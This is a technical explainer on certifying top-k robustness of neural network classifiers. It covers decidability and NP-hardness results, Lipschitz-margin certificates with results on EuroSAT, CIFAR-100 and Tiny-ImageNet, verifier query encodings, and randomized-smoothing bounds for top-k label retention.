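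Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, prove a much more general theorem with the same comparison. It covers sentences that use any computable functions and in which "for every" and "there exists" range over bounded intervals. The δ-strengthening of a sentence requires each quantity to exceed δ instead of 0. Given any such sentence and any positive rational δ, their algorithm reports either that the sentence is true or that its δ-strengthening is false.

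The algorithm first converts the sentence into a single number. It replaces "for every" and "and" with a minimum, and "there exists" and "or" with a maximum. Minima and maxima of computable functions over bounded intervals are computable, so the algorithm can approximate this number and compare it with δ/2.

A top-k claim over a box-shaped ball has this form, so the test can use the network's actual scores throughout the ball instead of the rough limit c. For winner containment in a set A, the number is the smallest value, anywhere in the ball, of the highest score in A minus the highest score outside A. For set invariance, the lowest score in A replaces the highest score in A.

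The conversion also shows why it matters whether a single k must work for the whole ball. In the earlier example with K = 2, highway scores 3, river 2 + 2z and pasture 1, with z between −1 and 1. If k must be fixed for the whole ball, the program finds the worst margin for each k and keeps the larger one. Both are −1, so no single k works. If k may depend on the input, the program takes the better margin at each z and finds the minimum over z. That minimum is 1, at z = 0, so some k works at every input. The two readings therefore give results that differ by 2, in a network whose scores never exceed 4.

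### ReLU networks with rational weights

Ties cause no such trouble when a program has exact descriptions of the network and the ball. Suppose the network has only ReLU units and rational weights, and the ball has flat sides and rational corners, like the ℓ∞ ball around a stored image. A program can then decide the unique-winner claim and every top-k claim.

Each ReLU unit is either active, when it passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs 0. Once the program fixes which units are active, every score is a linear function of the input. Checking whether pasture can reach highway's score somewhere in the ball is then a linear program, a set of linear inequalities to satisfy together, which existing algorithms can solve efficiently. Trying every pattern of active and inactive units gives an exact answer, even if two labels tie.

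With n units there can be 2ⁿ patterns. The collision-avoidance networks that *Reluplex* verifies have 300 ReLU units each, so trying every pattern could mean solving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It uses one variable for each unit's input and another for its output, and temporarily allows these to violate the ReLU rule. It then fixes the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when this isn't enough. Many units never need a split, but the running time is still exponential in the worst case.

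*Reluplex* also states that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Here, a yes answer means that the ball contains a violation.

The original proof had gaps. Its argument that the problem is in NP was to guess a violating input, run the network on it and check the scores. Sälzer and Lange object in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that nothing in this argument limits how many digits the input needs. They instead guess the pattern of active units, which takes one bit per unit, and then solve the linear program. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also use this argument to derive the missing limit, showing that if any input violates the property, one with a short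 description does too.

The hardness proof encodes logical formulas as networks whose inputs should be 0 for false and 1 for true. The original design included a small component meant to reject values in between, but it accepts every number from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange fix this and show that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

Their single-layer construction can be turned into a question about a unique winner, a step that they do not take themselves. For the formula "X or Y or Z", let highway have the constant score 1.5 and let river score

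|x − ½| + |y − ½| + |z − ½| − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. With all inputs between 0 and 1, river's score reaches 1.5 only if each input is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1, in which case the inputs make the formula true. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, and at its centre highway leads by 1.5. A longer formula needs one absolute value per variable and one ReLU term per clause, and highway's score becomes half the number of variables.

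Highway is therefore the unique winning label throughout the ball exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. No known algorithm can decide this for every formula in less than exponential time. For every fixed K, adding K − 1 copies of highway produces a top-K question that is equally hard.

Sälzer and Lange add that claims about every input are coNP-complete, so violations are easy to check, though proofs may not be. Top-k claims fit this pattern. A single input can refute set invariance, winner containment or retention. Relaxed top-K robustness may need up to K inputs, one for each k, because different inputs can break different sets. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true claims have no short certificate, whatever proof format a verifier uses.

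The hardness comes from the number of ReLU units. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit. But it stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is either 0, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

### Networks with exponentials

An exact decision procedure may not exist for networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which use the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links this question to one that Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order. He asked whether one still exists when the statements may also use the exponential function, and the problem was still open in 2023.

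Tarski asked whether a procedure could decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. There is a proof that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units, where NLReLU outputs ln(ReLU(x) + 1), exactly when such a procedure exists. The procedure would settle any question about such a network because these statements can describe every unit. For example, the equation (exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x) describes a sigmoid unit with input x and output y.

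The converse is harder, because the layers of a network only multiply by constants, while Tarski's statements can multiply two unknowns. Isac and colleagues recover the logarithm by combining units. Writing σ for the sigmoid function, they show that for x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

since all the other logarithms cancel. Multiplication then follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. With these two operations, questions about networks can express everything that Tarski's problem requires.

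This direction of the proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not show that it is undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Their theorem covers all linear conditions on inputs and outputs, so it leaves open whether questions about the winning labels in a ball are as hard as the general problem.

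A second theorem in the same paper reduces every such condition to asking whether one output can be 0 or more. For example, pasture breaks winner containment in {highway, river} if its score p reaches both highway's score h and river's score r at the same input. That happens exactly when

−ReLU(h − p) − ReLU(r − p) ≥ 0.

For a strict inequality such as y < 0, the construction adds an input ε between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and replaces the inequality with −ε − y ≥ 0. Any ε that satisfies this proves that y is negative, and the verifier has to find such an ε along with the image.

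Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem becomes NP-complete for networks with ReLU and sigmoid units if the user accepts an error tolerance in this output. The theorem of Gao and colleagues covers any network with computable units, but it requires bounded inputs and a tolerance. If either is missing, the general problem is undecidable.

Gao and colleagues also describe an algorithm that reports either that a sentence is false or that a slightly weakened version of it is true. For a top-k claim, the weakened version allows an outsider to overtake a member of the set by less than δ, so proving it does not certify the top-k set. Certification requires the algorithm that uses the strengthened claim, because when that algorithm reports "true", the original claim holds.

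The effect of a tolerance also depends on where it enters the calculation. Isac and colleagues contrast a tolerance in the final output with one at every unit, and leave the relation between them to later work. If a procedure allows an error of 0.01 at each unit and later layers multiply one of these errors by 50, the final score can be wrong by 0.5, more than twice highway's lead over river.

Depth also affects the running time. For bounded "there exists" sentences with functions such as exp and sin, Gao and colleagues show the tolerant problem is NP-complete, but they assume a program can evaluate each expression in polynomial time. They warn that long chains of composed functions can break this assumption, and a deep network is such a chain.

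The unique-winner claim and the top-k claims have the same status in every setting below.

| Network and ball | Can a program decide the claims? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units, rational weights, flat-sided ball | Yes, exactly | coNP-complete |
| Quantized network, finitely many inputs | Yes, exactly | PSPACE-hard for general conditions on bits, so probably harder than the ReLU case |
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | Yes, exactly | Exact methods rely on Tarski's procedure, which is very slow |
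| Several layers with sigmoid or tanh units | Yes, if Tarski's question has a positive answer; otherwise unknown | Open |
| Any computable units, box-shaped ball, tolerance δ | Yes, except that both answers are allowed when the margin is between 0 and δ | Depends on the cost of evaluating the network |

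## How is a top-k set certified by deterministic bounds?

An exact procedure may have to try every pattern of active and inactive units, which is too slow for interactive use. *Relaxing Local Robustness* describes a network that certifies its own top-k sets with little more work than computing the scores once. The network uses precomputed bounds on how fast the difference between two scores can change as the image changes. These bounds are deterministic, so the guarantee doesn't have the small probability of error of methods based on random noise.

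### From score differences to a set

Let sᵢ(x) be the score of label i at the centre x of a ball of radius ε, and let K be the largest set size that the user accepts. The certifier works in four steps:

1. For each pair of labels j and i, take a Lipschitz bound Lⱼᵢ for the difference sⱼ − sᵢ. Within the ball, this difference can change by at most εLⱼᵢ.
2. For each k from 1 to K and each label j in the top-k set, compute j's margin over the outsiders, which is sⱼ(x) minus the largest value of sᵢ(x) + εLⱼᵢ for any label i outside the set.
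3. For each k, take the smallest of these margins and call it mₖ. If mₖ is positive, no outsider can reach any member of the set.
4. Take the largest of m₁, …, m_K and call it m. If m is positive, at least one of the K sets is constant.

In the satellite example, εLⱼᵢ is 0.6 for every pair. Pasture is the highest-scoring class outside the top-2 set, so river's margin in that set is 3.9 − (1.0 + 0.6) = 2.3.

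| Label | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| River | outside | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Pasture | outside | outside | −0.1 |
| Smallest margin mₖ | −0.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

Only the top-2 set has a positive margin, so the certifier reports {highway, river}.

Leino and Fredrikson build the decision into the network by adding an output ⊥, whose score is the highest ordinary score minus m. With K = 3, m is 2.3 and ⊥ scores 4.1 − 2.3 = 1.8, well below highway's score. With K = 1, m is −0.4 and ⊥ has the highest score, 4.5, so the network abstains. For K = 1, this is the tighter version of the network that Leino and colleagues had built for single labels.

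If m is 0, ⊥ ties with the top label. Software that lists ⊥ last and breaks ties by choosing the lowest index would then print an uncertified label. A program can avoid this by testing directly whether m is positive.

If several mₖ are positive, the smallest of the certified sets is the most informative.

### Where the pairwise bounds come from

In most classifiers, each score is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. The difference between two scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same values, and its weight vector is the difference between the two scores' weight vectors. Multiplying the length of this difference vector by a Lipschitz bound for the hidden layer gives Lⱼᵢ in the ℓ₂ norm. If highway has the weights (3, 4) and river has (3, 3), the vectors have lengths of 5 and about 4.2, and their difference has a length of 1. Adding separate bounds for the two scores would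 therefore give a bound about nine times as large.

A classifier with 100 labels has 4,950 pairs, and a program needs to compute their bounds only once after training.

A simpler certificate uses one Lipschitz bound L for the whole list of scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz bounds, divide the winner's lead by √2·L to get a certified radius in the ℓ₂ norm. The √2 appears because one score can rise while another falls. The same reasoning applies further down the list, although their theorem covers only first place. The top-k set is constant within any radius below

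(s(k) − s(k+1)) / (√2·L),

where s(k) is again the kth highest score at the centre.

If L is 3 and ε is 0.141, differences can change by about 0.6, as in the satellite example. The certified radius is about 0.05 for highway alone, 0.68 for the top two and 0.12 for the top three, so the top-two set stays the same within almost five times the requested radius.

### Why a positive margin is enough

Suppose that ⊥ scores strictly below the top label. Its score is the top score minus m, so m is positive. Since m is the largest of finitely many margins, there is a k ≤ K with mₖ > 0. Fix this k, and let j be any label in the top-k set and i any label outside it. By the definition of mₖ,

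sⱼ(x) − sᵢ(x) − εLⱼᵢ ≥ mₖ.

Now take any x′ in the ball. Its distance from x is at most ε, so the difference between the two scores has changed by at most εLⱼᵢ. Therefore

sⱼ(x′) − sᵢ(x′) ≥ sⱼ(x) − sᵢ(x) − εLⱼᵢ ≥ mₖ > 0.

Every label in the set still scores higher than every label outside it at x′. If the set has exactly k labels, it is also the top-k set at x′.

In the proof, k is chosen before x′, so the same set works for the whole ball. The proof also gives a margin that holds throughout the ball. In the satellite example, highway and river each score at least 2.3 higher than both pasture and forest at every input. A program that has only approximate scores can still use the certificate by replacing mₖ with a positive rational lower bound.

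### Restricting the sets to permitted groups

For affinity robustness, the certifier ignores every k whose top-k set doesn't fit inside a permitted group. The rest of the construction and the proof stay the same, with K equal to the size of the largest group.

If the permitted groups are {highway, pasture} and {river, forest}, only k = 1 remains for the satellite image. The margin for k = 1 is −0.4, so the network returns ⊥ even though its top-2 set never changes.

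### Training for certifiable margins

An ordinary network would return ⊥ for most images because the product of its layers' Lipschitz bounds is typically far too large. Brau and colleagues explain that a better estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't solve this alone, because ordinary training does not push decision boundaries away from the images.

During training, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥, the output for abstaining, as an additional label that is never correct. Ordinary training then penalizes the network for abstaining as well as for choosing a wrong label, which favours small Lipschitz bounds and large margins. Leino and Fredrikson do the same with the relaxed ⊥. Their network doesn't need to abstain if it has a large gap after any of the first K places, so it doesn't always have to separate first place from second.

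The power method estimates how far each layer can stretch a change by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights. It runs for two steps on each training batch and until convergence before testing. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early could produce an unsound certificate.

### Results from 2021

Leino and Fredrikson tested the method on datasets with many labels or easily confused ones. EuroSAT, the source of the labels in the satellite example, assigns each 64-by-64-pixel patch one of ten land-use labels, even if the patch shows a highway crossing a river. The other image datasets were CIFAR-100, with 100 labels, and Tiny-ImageNet, with 200.

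All the results below use an ℓ₂ radius of 0.141. They are averages over ten runs, except the standard result for Tiny-ImageNet, which comes from earlier work by Leino and colleagues. The last column is certified accuracy divided by the share of images the network did not reject.

| Dataset and guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy without attack | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
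| EuroSAT, single label | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 | 94% |
| EuroSAT, relaxed top-3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 | 98% |
| EuroSAT, affinity with highway and river | 0.798 | 0.170 | 0.917 | 96% |
| EuroSAT, affinity with highway, river and crops | 0.819 | 0.151 | 0.930 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, single label | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, relaxed top-5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, affinity by superclass | 0.323 | 0.599 | 0.520 | 81% |
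| Tiny-ImageNet, single label | 0.224 | 0.639 | 0.346 | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, relaxed top-5 | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.537 | 50% |

These accuracies measure different claims. The standard network counts as correct on an image only if it certifies the correct label alone. The relaxed network counts as correct if that label is anywhere in the largest set it certifies. Suppose the top-1 set {highway} and the top-2 set {highway, river} are both constant over the ball, and the image shows a river. The relaxed network counts as correct, although highway scores highest at every input in the ball. The rise from 0.749 to 0.908 on EuroSAT therefore doesn't mean that the network's top label is correct under attack for another 16% of images.

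On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed network certified 19 percentage points more images, but its certified accuracy was only 5 points higher. About half of its certified sets did not contain the correct label, even though each set could hold up to five labels. Errors were less common among images certified with the single-label guarantee.

Part of the improvement may come from training rather than from the easier criterion. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a top-1 guarantee to 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected, or about 3% of all test images. Leino and Fredrikson do not report how many images lost a top-1 guarantee, so the net effect is unclear. Scoring the standard network by the relaxed criterion would help separate the two causes, but the published results don't include this.

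The individual EuroSAT certificates often make sense. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed one certified 72% of those. The certified set might contain highway and annual crop for a road through a field, or highway and residential buildings for a road near houses. Many river images received sets that included highway, because a river and a road can look almost the same at this resolution.

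The affinity groups are based on these confusions. In one version, each label has a permitted group containing that label, highway and river, which raised certified accuracy by 5 points over the standard network. Also allowing annual and permanent crops to share a group brought the total gain to 7 points, a little under half the gain from the relaxed top-3 guarantee.

On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network was trained without information about the 20 superclasses, yet for 78% of the images it certified, the set fell within a single superclass. Rejecting the other 22% would raise its rejection rate from 56% to about 66%. The network trained with the superclasses as permitted groups rejected only 60%, so using the groups during training worked better than filtering the outputs afterwards.

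For ACAS Xu's aircraft advisories, Leino and Fredrikson allowed a certified set to contain two adjacent advisories. Their network certified and correctly classified 74.9% of inputs at a radius of 0.01 and rejected 19.5%, and it could check a whole batch in milliseconds. The earlier *DeepSafe* method of Gopinath and colleagues needed an average of 7.6 hours for each region it certified, and 16% of its attempts timed out after 12 hours.

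The two methods differ in speed, but they were measured on different tasks. *DeepSafe* analysed a network not trained for certification and searched for the largest safe radius. Leino and Fredrikson fixed the radius in advance and trained a new network on synthetic data labelled by an existing one. Their method would not certify an aircraft's existing network unless that network's Lipschitz bounds happened to be small.

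### Certified accuracy since 2021

By 2026, single-label certificates had overtaken these top-5 results at the same ℓ₂ radius of 36/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 36.0% and 27.7% for the relaxed top-5 networks of 2021. With additional images from a generative model, the CIFAR-100 result rises to 55.2%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, certified accuracy is 41.2%.

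The best network from 2025 in their comparison, BRONet, certified 40.2% on CIFAR-100, 29.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and 37.6% on ImageNet without generated images.

LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These layers don't amplify changes, so the product of their Lipschitz bounds is 1, and this bound is much tighter than the equivalent product for an ordinary network. LipNeXt leaves out attention, the central component of transformer models, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. It is also far larger than the 2021 networks, with 256 million parameters for the 44.1% result and two billion for ImageNet. Comparing its results with those from 2021 therefore doesn't show how much a relaxed guarantee would add now.

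Nobody seems to have repeated the top-k comparison on these newer networks. If a network's full list of scores has a Lipschitz bound of 1, differences between scores can change by at most √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. A first attempt would therefore take little work: researchers could save the scores for the test images and count how often at least one of the first K gaps between ranked scores exceeds 0.2. A full repetition would also need new training, since training for single labels does little to produce large gaps further down the list.

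Results in the ℓ∞ norm are harder to compare with the ℓ₂ results above. Melis and colleagues certified 28.19% of Tiny-ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. This allows changes with an ℓ₂ length of up to 0.43, three times the radius above, but it doesn't allow a single pixel value to change by 36/255, which the ℓ₂ ball does. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. SortNet, a specialized network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, had already reached 40.39% at the larger radius. All these figures are also for single labels.

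### Putting the claims to a general verifier

For a network without small Lipschitz bounds, one can use a general verifier such as α,β-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual task as deciding whether every input that satisfies one condition produces outputs that satisfy another. For a top-k claim, the input condition is that the input lies in the ball. The user ranks the labels at the centre, then uses the verifier to search for an input in the ball whose outputs break the claim.

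The encodings below follow from the definitions, not from any tool's documentation. They treat ties as violations. Let n be the number of labels.

| Claim | What a violation looks like | Number of queries | For n = 100 and k or K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique winner | A rival reaches the winner | n − 1 | 99 |
| Set invariance | An outsider reaches a member | k(n − k) | 475 |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | For each k up to K, an outsider reaches a member | K(n − K) + K(K − 1)/2 | 485 |
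| Winner containment | One outsider reaches every member at the same input | n − k, with k inequalities each | 95 |
| Label retention | k rivals reach the label at the same input | (n − 1) choose k, with k inequalities each | 71,523,144 |

Certifying that the top-k set stays the same requires only pairwise comparisons between labels. For the satellite image with k = 2, four checks determine whether the score of pasture or forest can reach that of highway or river. Certifying relaxed top-K robustness takes little more computation, because the checks for different values of k share most of their pairs.

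A single violation can also rule out several values of k. If the label ranked seventh at the centre can reach the score of the label ranked third, the top-3, top-4, top-5 and top-6 sets all fail.

Winner containment requires inequalities that hold together. For A = {highway, river}, one query asks whether some input has

pasture ≥ highway and pasture ≥ river,

and another asks the same about forest. Checking the inequalities separately can give the wrong result. In the earlier network where highway and river take turns at winning, pasture passes highway at one end of the ball and river at the other. It never passes both at the same input, so winner containment holds.

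Replacing "and" with "or" would make the query check set invariance. For this network, the verifier would then report a violation of a claim the user never meant to make. If the user meant to check set invariance but wrote "and", the verifier could certify a set that changes.

Incomplete verifiers, which compute bounds instead of exact minima, usually handle one linear expression at a time. They can sometimes prove winner containment by using a weighted average of the scores of the labels in A, because the highest score in A is at least as large as any such average. If the average always exceeds pasture's score, pasture cannot win. In the same network, equal weights for highway and river give a worst-case lead over pasture of exactly 0, and no other weights do better, so the proof fails. Splitting the ball in the middle fixes this, because highway beats pasture by at least 1 on one half and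 river does so on the other.

### The cost of label retention

A label drops out of the top k only if at least k other labels score higher than it at the same input. Testing every group of k other labels takes three queries with four labels in total and k = 2, but more than 71 million with 100 labels and k = 5.

Pairwise queries can often avoid this. The user first checks whether each rival can reach the label's score anywhere in the ball. If fewer than k rivals can, the label stays in the top k. In the satellite example, only highway can outrank river, so three queries prove that river stays in the top two. If k or more rivals can reach the label's score, the user still has to find out whether k of them can do so at the same point. In the earlier example where pasture always scored 2, each of the other three labels passed it in a separate part of the ball, so all three pairwise queries find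 a violation even though pasture never falls below second place.

Another option is to add the ranking to the network. A single ReLU unit can put two scores in order, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Repeating this operation computes the fifth-highest score among 99 rivals, using 480 extra ReLU units. The verifier can then use one query instead of 71 million to check whether that score reaches the label's own. But it may have to split many of the added units into active and inactive cases, which may still take exponential time.

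### Tools for these queries

Roy and colleagues criticize the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, for lacking a formal syntax and for allowing only one network with one input and one output, though a top-k claim needs no more than one such network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, users find it difficult to check whether a VNN-LIB specification is correct, which matters if a claim requires hundreds of queries and one wrong connective changes its meaning.

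*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an algorithm that automatically translates a higher-level specification into such queries. A user could state a top-k claim once, and the compiler would generate the list of comparisons.

Verifiers have handled winner containment since *Reluplex* checked which advisories the ACAS Xu networks could give. There does not seem to be a benchmark for top-k claims about image classifiers, so nobody has measured how much longer they take to verify than single-label claims. The number of queries is only a rough guide to the total time, because a pair of labels with a wide gap may need a fraction of a second and a close pair may time out. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image just for a single-label claim.

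A network that was not trained for certification can also remain hard to verify under the weaker top-k claim. De Palma trained one CIFAR-10 network against attacks and another for certification, and tested both on 500 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first network resisted a strong attack on about 73% of the full test set, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images for it, compared with 64.4% for the second. A top-k claim would help with images where the bounds leave two labels possible for first place, but not where the bounds are too loose to separate any labels.

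Trying a fast method first can save computing time. According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, a Lipschitz check takes milliseconds per input, though its usual proof assumes exact real arithmetic. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run a fast verifier on every image and pass only the unproved ones to a slower verifier. In a test on handwritten digits, this reduced the running time from 156 minutes to 72. It also raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, because the slower verifier had failed to finish on some images that the fast one could prove.

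Set invariance can be certified pair by pair, with different methods proving different pairs. A fast bound might show that the scores for pasture and forest never reach the score for highway, and a slower verifier might show that they never reach the score for river. If both methods are sound for the same network and ball, these four results together certify highway and river as the top-2 set, even if neither method could prove all four alone.

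## How is a top-k label certified from noise or votes?

Deterministic bounds require a network's weights, and they are often too loose to separate any labels when the network is large and was not trained for certification. Randomized smoothing and voting defences need only the network's output labels. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, and voting defences run it on many small pieces of the image. Both then rank the labels by how often the network outputs them.

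Researchers have used both noise and votes to certify label retention, the claim that a named label stays in the top k. The certificate covers only the combined ranking, so the network's answer to the original image may still be easy to change.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. The user chooses a noise level σ and adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to every number in the image. The base classifier outputs each label with some probability when given a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest probabilities.

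Suppose the base classifier labels 40% of the noisy copies of a satellite image as highway, 35% as river, 15% as pasture and 10% as forest. The smoothed top-2 set is then highway and river.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains intuitively why this ranking is stable. A small change to an image can change the base classifier's output arbitrarily, but it hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, because most noisy copies of the original image could also have come from the altered one.

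To measure the effect, let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. If a label has probability p at the image x, then at x + δ its probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ₂ length of the change. With σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.1, highway's 0.40 could fall to 0.33 or rise to 0.48. These limits come from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. A label loses the most when the inputs that receive it lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the image moves directly away from them.

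For k = 1, the named label must stay ahead of its strongest rival. If the label has probability p and the rival has probability q, the label stays first within the radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For highway and river, this is 0.25 × (−0.253 + 0.385), or about 0.033. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, this worst-case argument has given better results than earlier arguments based on differential privacy.

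The formula is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates because Φ⁻¹(p), treated as a label's score, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier is. The noise therefore provides the Lipschitz bound that an ordinary network lacks.

### Why the rivals share their probability

A label drops out of the top k only if k other labels catch up with it on the same image. The simplest certificate compares the label with the weakest of its k strongest rivals, since that rival is furthest behind. But this comparison ignores the constraint that the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1.

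Suppose highway has probability 0.40, and river and pasture have 0.30 each. Comparing highway with one rival gives a radius of 0.068 for both k = 1 and k = 2, because the rivals are equal. To push highway out of the top two, however, an attacker must raise both rivals to highway's level at once. At any distance below 0.089, highway keeps more than 1/3 of the probability, so the two rivals together have less than 2/3. At least one of them therefore has less than 1/3, and highway stays in the top two.

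The theorem of Jia and colleagues extends this reasoning to any k. It uses the following quantities, in slightly simplified notation:

- p is a lower bound on the probability of the named label l at the image x.
- Each rival has an upper bound on its probability, and the k rivals with the largest upper bounds are the ones that matter.
- For each t from 1 to k, qₜ is the sum of the upper bounds of the t weakest of those k rivals.

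The label l stays in the smoothed top-k set under every change with ℓ₂ length below R, where R is the only solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(qₜ) + R/σ) / t.

The left side is the lowest probability that l can have at distance R. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the least probable of the k rivals at that distance.

The proof treats a group of t rivals as a single label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, their total probability at distance R is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(qₜ) + R/σ). At least one of the t rivals has a probability no larger than this bound divided by t, because the smallest of t numbers is no larger than their average. Among the k rivals with the largest upper bounds, the t weakest give the lowest limit for each t because they have the smallest total. The limit also holds for any other k rivals, since their upper bounds are no larger. As long as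 l's probability stays above the limit, fewer than k labels can equal or exceed it.

In practice, one can solve the equation for each t and keep the largest radius. The results below use the original satellite probabilities and σ = 0.5.

| k | Radius from t = 1 | Radius from t = 2 | Radius from t = 3 | Certified radius for highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | | | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.132 | | 0.196 |
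| 3 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.260 |

The radius is about six times as large for k = 2 as for k = 1, because highway then only has to rank above pasture. Sharing makes no difference here for k = 2 but helps slightly for k = 3, where pasture and forest would both have to catch up with highway.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, under mild conditions on the bounds. For any change longer than R, they construct a base classifier that fits the same bounds but for which l leaves the top k. The construction assigns l to the region that loses the most probability, then divides the remaining inputs so that all k rivals gain enough to push l out. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the base classifier than how often it outputs each label. A particular network may well keep l in the top k beyond R.

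### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certifier classifies n random noisy copies of the input and counts the labels. Jia and colleagues use 100,000 copies in their experiments. The user also chooses α, the permitted probability that the resulting bounds are wrong. In most of the experiments, α is 0.001.

The first of two methods for obtaining the bounds, BinoCP, looks only at the count for the named label. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding a probability from a count, to get the lower bound p. All the rivals together then have at most 1 − p. In this case the equation has a simple solution, which follows from the theorem although the paper doesn't state it:

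R = σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

A label with more than 1/(k + 1) of the probability must be in the top k, because k other labels with at least as much would bring the total above 1. The radius is the distance at which the label could fall to that threshold. For k = 1, the threshold is one half and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p), which many papers on smoothing use.

Under this formula, a larger k can lower the probability a label needs. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, a label needs about 84% of the probability for k = 1, 63% for k = 3 and 51% for k = 5.

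The second method, SimuEM, bounds each label's probability separately. Each bound may be wrong with probability at most α/c, where c is the number of labels, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most α. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and α = 0.001, each bound may be wrong with probability at most one in a million. Jia and colleagues found that SimuEM is better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones. A label with a large radius has most of the probability, so BinoCP's 1 − p is already a good upper bound for the other labels.

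Suppose the classifier labels exactly 40% of 100,000 noisy copies of the satellite image as highway, 35% as river, 15% as pasture and 10% as forest. With α = 0.001, SimuEM reduces the radius for highway from 0.033 to about 0.026 for k = 1, and from 0.196 to about 0.188 for k = 2. With only 1,000 copies in the same proportions, the bounds for highway and river overlap, so the certifier abstains for k = 1. For k = 2, it still certifies a radius of about 0.12.

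The equation has no general solution formula when t is greater than 1, so the program solves it by binary search. As R increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the two sides are equal at only one value of R. The program repeatedly halves an interval containing that value until the interval is shorter than 0.00001, then returns the lower end. If the arithmetic is exact, the reported radius is therefore slightly too small rather than too large. If no value of t gives a positive radius, the program abstains.

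### What the confidence level covers

With α = 0.001, the probability that the program issues a false certificate for a given image is at most 0.1%. This probability is over the random noise, with the image held fixed. Across 50,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 50. Repeating the procedure with new noise until it succeeds would invalidate the stated confidence, because each attempt adds another chance of error.

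The evidence for the certificate here is a gap between a lower and an upper confidence bound. This evidence is correct only with high probability, whereas a deterministic certificate contains proof of its inequality.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A user who certifies an image with 100,000 noisy copies and then runs the base classifier once on the original has no guarantee for that prediction. To use the smoothed classifier, the user must sample again for each new image.

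Jia and colleagues' PREDICT procedure ranks the labels by their counts and compares each of the first k labels with the next one down. For each pair, it tests whether the difference in counts could be due to chance if both labels were equally likely. If any test is inconclusive, PREDICT abstains. The probability that it returns a wrong top-k set is at most α.

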